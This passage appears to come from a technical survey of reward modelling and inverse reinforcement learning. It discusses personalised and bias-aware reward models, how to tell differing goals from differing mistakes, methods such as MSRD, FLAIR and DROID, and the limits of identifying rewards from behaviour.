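All the reward models above output a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the answers and writes a judgement, often with its reasoning. The two kinds need different tests. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a scoring model is correct if it gives the preferred answer the higher score, and a generative one is correct if it chooses that answer when asked. A model can also do both. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes one that writes an evaluation for a particular user before giving a score, which takes longer than scoring directly.

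A generative model can represent a person in words instead of a latent code. Ryan and colleagues prompt a language model to guess why a user preferred certain answers, keep the guesses that help predict the user's other choices, and condense them into a short description. With a 70-billion-parameter model, adding this description and some example choices raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 57% to 62%. A pooled scoring model of the same size reached 71%.

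The descriptions are readable, so they can be checked against what people say they want. Another language model judged that 56% of them strongly matched the wishes the same person had stated beforehand, while 46% to 47% strongly matched those of a randomly chosen person. The descriptions therefore contain some information about the individual, but much of their content would fit almost anyone.

### Giving less weight to biased judgements

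People may also disagree because some of them are mistaken. In the Linda problem, a psychology experiment, people read about a woman who was a committed activist as a student. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A pooled reward model would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

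*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each recorded choice its own β, which multiplies the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

A language model judge estimates D, the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ and the steepness k come from tests on separate data.

Suppose that three out of four people give the wrong answer about Linda, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5. If the judge sets D at 0.9 for the wrong answer and 0.1 for the right one, β is 0.018 for each wrong choice and 0.982 for the right one. When the two answers have equal scores, each choice raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's in proportion to β. The three wrong choices have a combined β of 0.054, so the right answer ends up with the higher score. As in the bakery-route example, using the same positive β for every choice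 could not reverse the majority.

One test of the method used a dataset covering 29 kinds of bias, with simulated annotators who gave three biased answers for every correct one. A language model answered 42.4% of new questions correctly before training, 67.6% after training with the method, and about 1.7% after training with the same β for every choice. With five biased answers for every correct one, the method still reached 53.5%. On a smaller dataset it scored 49%, compared with 9% to 10% for a fixed β, but that test had only 21 questions.

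The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each kind of bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong.

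In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judge supplies the normative assumption about which choices are mistakes. The questions in these tests had right answers, so that assumption could be checked, but the choice between essay tips and grant information has no right answer. If the judge wrongly treated the low-income students' choices as a bias, it would lower their β, and the reward model would reflect their preferences even less.

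## Can a model tell a different goal from a different skill or mistake?

Two people may act differently because they want different things, or because they want the same thing and make different mistakes. A record of their behaviour can fit both explanations equally well.

### Two accounts of the same mornings

Cara and Dev each choose between a quiet route to work and a route past the bakery. Cara takes the quiet route on 80% of mornings, and Dev takes the bakery route on 80%. Suppose both find the quiet route more pleasant by a reward of 1.39, but the pastries pull Dev towards the bakery as strongly as a reward of 2.77 would. Dev may enjoy pastries while Cara has no interest in them. Or both may prefer to go without pastries, but Dev gives in to temptation.

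| | Different goals, equal skill | Same goal, different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cara's better route | Quiet, by 1.39 | Quiet, by 1.39 |
| Dev's better route | Bakery, by 1.39 | Quiet, by 1.39 |
| Temptation acting on Dev | None | 2.77 towards the bakery |
| Chance that Cara takes the quiet route | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that Dev takes the bakery route | 80% | 80% |
| Best route for an assistant to choose for Dev | Bakery | Quiet |

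With β = 1, each possible record has the same probability under both accounts, so an observer who starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after observing ten years of mornings.

If Dev's goal differs from Cara's, he loses an average of 0.28 a morning when left alone and 1.39 when an assistant always sends him along the quiet route. If he is giving in to temptation, he loses 1.11 a morning when left alone and nothing when the assistant always sends him along the quiet route. If the two explanations are equally likely, the expected loss is 0.69 whether the assistant always picks the bakery route, always picks the quiet route or does nothing, so the assistant has no reason, based on the record, to prefer any of the three.

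Differences in skill cause a similar problem. Suppose one walker takes the quiet route on 90% of mornings and another takes it on 60%. If β = 1 for both, the first prefers the quiet route by 2.20 and the second by only 0.41. But the same choices could also mean that both prefer it by 2.20 and the second chooses less carefully, with β = 0.18. Suppose a reminder would annoy the second walker enough to lower their reward by 0.5. It would be a bad idea if their β is 1, because they lose only 0.16 a morning to mistakes on average, but a good one if their β is 0.18, because they lose 0.88.

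### Why a better fit does not settle the question

A model with a single reward and a single error rate has to treat Cara and Dev as one walker who takes each route half the time. A model with two modes can give each of them an 80% chance of taking their usual route. After ten typical mornings each, their choices are about 47 times as probable under the two-mode model. This is good evidence that Cara and Dev differ, but both accounts in the table have two modes, so the comparison doesn't favor either account.

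If a multi-modal reward model assumes that everyone makes the same kind of error, it will represent Dev as liking the bakery route. Expertise estimation assumes a shared goal, so it can represent him as biased instead. Both explanations predict the same choices, so testing them on held-out mornings cannot show which is right.

Some definitions of a mode combine goals and strategies. Mone and colleagues define each mode's reward as representing the task intention and, if there is one, the strategy for carrying it out. This is reasonable for sorting behaviour, but two modes may then share a goal and differ only in strategy.

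### Splitting a reward into a task and a style

Some methods impose a division. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, introduced multi-strategy reward distillation (MSRD). It assumes that people who follow strategy i act on the reward

R_i = R_task + α_i S_i

where everyone shares R_task, S_i belongs to one strategy, and α_i is a weight that the researchers set in advance. In tennis, the shared part would be winning, and the individual part might be a taste for rushing the net.

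The observer must know which strategy each demonstration follows. MSRD then trains an AIRL discriminator and a policy for each strategy, with R_i as the reward inside the discriminator. For each strategy, reward training maximises

E_demo[log D_i] + E_π[log(1 − D_i)] − α_i E[|S_i|]

The first two terms fit the behaviour, as in ordinary AIRL. The third penalises large strategy rewards but does not penalise R_task, so anything that helps to explain several strategies tends to move into R_task. The "distillation" in the method's name refers to this transfer.

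The penalty reflects an assumption that every demonstrator puts the task before their own style and performs the task nearly optimally. If an observer applies a similar rule to Cara and Dev, fitting their choices exactly while keeping the squares of the individual parts as small as possible, the shared reward is equal for both routes. Each person's style then adds 1.39 to the route they choose more often. With nine people like Dev and one like Cara, the shared reward is 1.11 higher for the bakery route. If Dev and the others are all giving in to temptation, the observer has mistaken their common error for the task.

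MSRD's formula has almost the same form as Beliaev and Pedarsani's, but MSRD treats the personal part as a preference to respect rather than an error to remove. The fitted numbers don't determine which interpretation is right, and Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that a model like theirs might also capture suboptimal behaviour.

### How well the split worked

Chen and colleagues first tested MSRD on simulated demonstrators with known rewards. In one task, a cart had to keep a pendulum upright, and the 20 strategies differed mainly in the angle at which they held it. In the other, a one-legged robot moved forwards by hopping or crawling. The table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones.

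| Reward | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task, pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task, one-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy, pendulum (average of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Strategy, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strategy, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

For the task rewards, AIRL learned one reward from all the demonstrations. For the strategy rewards, the researchers trained it separately on each strategy.

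In the pendulum test, some demonstrators leaned the pendulum left and others leaned it right, yet the task reward they shared in the learned model was highest when the pendulum was almost upright. But the test suited MSRD, because the program that generated the demonstrations added together a task reward and a reward for being distinctive, which is the structure MSRD assumes. If every demonstrator had leaned the pendulum left, the demonstrations would have contained little evidence that leaning was a style rather than part of the task.

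The team then asked ten people to guide a robot arm by hand through table tennis strokes, using a push, a slice or a topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 for the human demonstrations and 1.284 for copies that the researchers altered so that the ball was not returned.

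These results show that the task reward captured something about success. They do not test whether MSRD can separate a style from a mistake, because the researchers told participants which stroke to use and removed mistakes before training by keeping only successful returns that closely resembled that stroke.

### Learning styles without labels

Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, removed the need for strategy labels. Their method, FLAIR, takes demonstrations one at a time and first tries to reproduce each new one by blending policies it has already learned:

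action = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Here a_j is the action that policy j would take, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. FLAIR samples random weights and keeps those that bring the robot's path closest to the demonstration. If the match is good enough, FLAIR stores only the weights. Otherwise, it trains a new policy and reward with AIRL, and keeps them as a new strategy if they match the demonstration better than the blend does.

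FLAIR then updates the shared and individual rewards as MSRD does, but also uses each demonstration's strategy weights. If a demonstration has a weight of 0.25 on a strategy, it should be a quarter as probable under that strategy's reward as the demonstration that defined the strategy, so its total strategy reward should be lower by ln 4, or about 1.39. This helps the individual rewards reflect partial resemblances between demonstrations and strategies.

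On three simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each, FLAIR's task reward had a correlation with the true reward of 0.953 for the pendulum, 0.614 for Lunar Lander and 0.582 for a two-legged walker. Blending needed 77% fewer practice runs than training a new policy with AIRL. In a larger test, the researchers built 100 demonstrations from five basic policies, and FLAIR found 17 strategies for the pendulum, 10 for Lunar Lander and 6 for the walker. The number of strategies it finds is therefore a poor guide to the number of distinct styles.

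Blending can also make a mistake look like a style. In the earlier example of an obstacle in the road, an equal blend of passing on the left (−1) and passing on the right (+1) gives a position of 0, where the car hits the obstacle. If a driver hits the obstacle by accident, FLAIR could closely reproduce the crash with this blend and record the crash as that driver's personal mixture of two good strategies.

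Chen and colleagues trained a table tennis robot on four strokes that one person had demonstrated. They then asked 28 other people to show the robot their preferred stroke, watch it play in three ways, and rate each one.

| How the robot chose its stroke | Rating for the task | Rating for matching the user's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Best blend of the four strokes | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Trained from scratch on the user's demonstrations | 56.6 | 90.0 |
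| Deliberately poor blend | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The users rated the best blend significantly higher than the alternatives on both questions. They also distinguished success from style, since they rated training from scratch much higher than the poor blend for matching their preference but not for succeeding at the task. But they were rating the robot's movements, and a user can like a stroke even if the reward inferred from their demonstration is wrong.

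### The planners of a Mars rover

Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DROID*, applied a similar split to the work of NASA's experts, who plan paths for the Curiosity rover. A robot cannot safely learn by trial and error on Mars, so their method, DROID, uses only recorded data. It divides both the reward and the value of each action into a shared part and an individual part:

R_i = R_task + R_i,style

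Q_i = Q_task + Q_i,style

Training penalises the size of both individual parts. Sharing the values as well as the rewards lets each planner's policy draw on everyone's paths, which matters because each planner contributed only two to five days of driving.

The data covered 154 Martian days and 37 planners. The researchers treated each planner as a separate strategy. On days kept out of training, DROID's paths were 21% closer to the experts' than the best alternative's were, and they ended 90% closer to the destination.

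The evidence that the planners had different strategies is much weaker. A statistical comparison of their paths found significant differences in only seven of the 666 possible pairs of planners, and five of those seven involved the same planner. With so few days per planner, the test could easily have missed real differences. But the planners worked on different terrain, so part of what DROID learns as style may come from the terrain instead. The model describes each path by nine features, such as roughness and pitch, and a planner who responded to anything else would also seem to have a personal style.

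The Mars data don't record the planners' true rewards, but the team also tested DROID on Lunar Lander, where the true reward is known. With held-out demonstrations, the policy that DROID learned directly scored −2.0 under the true reward, while a new policy trained on DROID's inferred reward scored −25.3. Training the new policy without a simulator may explain part of this gap, but the result is still a reason not to treat good imitation as evidence of a good reward.

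### What a second environment can reveal

Observing the same person in a different environment can remove the shaping ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy demonstrator's rewards can be identified up to a constant if the observer sees the demonstrator pursue the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors.

The idea follows from their formula for all the rewards that fit one policy. If the same reward f produces policy π₁ in one environment and π₂ in another, both of these must hold for every state and action:

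f(s,a) = α log π₁(a|s) − γ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) + v₁(s)

f(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) − γ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) + v₂(s)

The observer knows everything on the right except the value functions v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, setting the right-hand sides equal gives n × k equations for 2n unknown values. If the environments are identical, these equations don't narrow down the rewards any further. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which never changes behaviour.

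For example, the walker from the first section might value the library at 3 or the side street itself at 2.7. Both rewards produce identical behaviour until roadworks turn the street into a dead end. A walker with the first reward then goes to the bakery on 88% of mornings, and one with the second on only 33%. If the observer sees nine visits to the bakery in ten mornings, the odds in favour of the first reward rise more than 1,000-fold.

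With limited data, two environments can differ enough to satisfy the theorem but still be too similar to infer the reward accurately. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showing that the possible error in the reward then depends on how much the environments' transition laws differ.

The theorem also assumes that the behavioural model is correct, so it does not solve the problem of Cara and Dev. If temptation pulls Dev towards every bakery he passes, a maximum-entropy model will infer, with growing confidence in each new town, that he likes pastries. Closing the bakery would not help either, because both accounts predict that Dev would then take the quiet route on 80% of mornings, like Cara.

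A useful test has to change the mistake without changing the goal. Suppose Dev must commit to a route the night before, when the smell of pastries cannot tempt him. He will choose the bakery route 80% of the time if he enjoys pastries, and the quiet route 80% of the time if he is trying to avoid them. Each choice therefore changes the odds between the two goals by a factor of four. But the observer has to assume that temptation fades with distance and that the evening's choice reflects Dev's real goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result for a single demonstrator explains why some such assumption is always necessary.

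### Known goals and direct questions

When the goal is known, an observer can attribute the remaining differences to skill or belief. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the researchers could estimate what each server believed about how serve direction affects the chance of winning. They attributed suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs.

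This works because winning probably outweighs almost everything else a professional wants during a match. Paying Dev to take the quiet route would be much less informative, because a payment worth 2.77 would raise his use of that route to 80% under both accounts. It would offset a real taste for pastries just as well as a temptation. A known reward can separate goals from errors only if it replaces the person's own goals or the observer already knows those goals.

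Asking Dev directly is simpler. Suppose he would say that he is trying to give up pastries 90% of the time if it were true, and 30% of the time if it were not, perhaps because it sounds virtuous. If he says it, the odds of the second account triple, because he is three times as likely to say it when it is true. This is weaker evidence than one evening's choice provides, but we could also ask whether he would welcome help in avoiding the bakery.

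In the table tennis study, users rated the robot's version of their stroke but did not say which parts of their demonstration they had intended. A player who swung late could have asked the robot to correct the timing and keep the spin. A method that only matches the recorded movement cannot separate the intended parts from the mistakes.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer can sometimes predict what someone will do next without knowing the full reward. Rawat and Rust cite work by economists showing that some predictions about changed conditions hold even when many rewards fit the data.

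We can work out some of these cases with the shaping formula. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, a prediction is safe if the change only adds a known amount to some reward or removes an option. The table compares the reward of the walker who likes the library with the observer's shaped reward, which places the value on the street instead. Both rewards fit the original behaviour, in which the walker takes the street on 68% of mornings.

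| Change | Street, predicted from the true reward | Street, predicted from the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery adds a charge worth 1 | 85% | 85% |
| The library closes, but the walker can still go home from the street | 12% | 12% |
| The library becomes half as rewarding | 38% | 68% |
| The street becomes a dead end | 12% | 67% |

The last two predictions fail for different reasons. Predicting the effect of halving a reward requires knowing its original size, but the shaped reward sets the library's value to zero. The dead end changes where an action leads, so the shaping terms no longer cancel.

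Predicting behaviour correctly is not enough to judge whether a change helps someone. A charge worth 1 on the bakery route would reduce Dev's use of it from 80% to 60% under both accounts. Leaving aside the money he pays, this reduction makes him worse off by 0.28 a morning if he enjoys pastries and better off by 0.28 if he is trying to avoid them.

Field experiments provide some evidence that such models can predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust report two studies, from 2006 and 2026, in which a model fitted only to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would respond. This is a harder test than predicting more of the same behaviour, but it doesn't show which responses served the participants' own goals.

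### What the Google Maps figures measure

The Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe learned how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved route quality by 16 to 24%, which is strong evidence that IRL can produce better routes at a very large scale, but route quality doesn't measure whether the model has recovered anyone's intentions.

Training on 110 million trips reduces sampling error, but it does not remove the shaping ambiguity or show which habits travellers would like to change. Route planning may not depend on this information because, as Skalse and Abate point out, imitation does not require the demonstrator's true intentions. Rawat and Rust similarly attribute the success of a separate study of Shanghai taxis partly to its aim, which was to match observed journeys rather than predict behaviour under changed conditions.

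Different ways of acting can also produce equally good results. Rawat and Rust cite racing programs that matched human lap times but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way, which no one could have seen from the lap times alone.

For a route planner, the difference matters most when the roads change. Closing a road only removes an option, so even a shaped reward can predict where traffic will go if the behavioural model is right. A new bridge adds an option no one has taken, so past trips do not determine its reward without further assumptions.

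The distinction also matters for individual travellers. A commuter who stays on the motorway because they have never noticed a quicker road can leave the same record as one who enjoys motorway driving. Recommending the motorway would match both commuters' past trips, but the first would rather hear about the quicker road.
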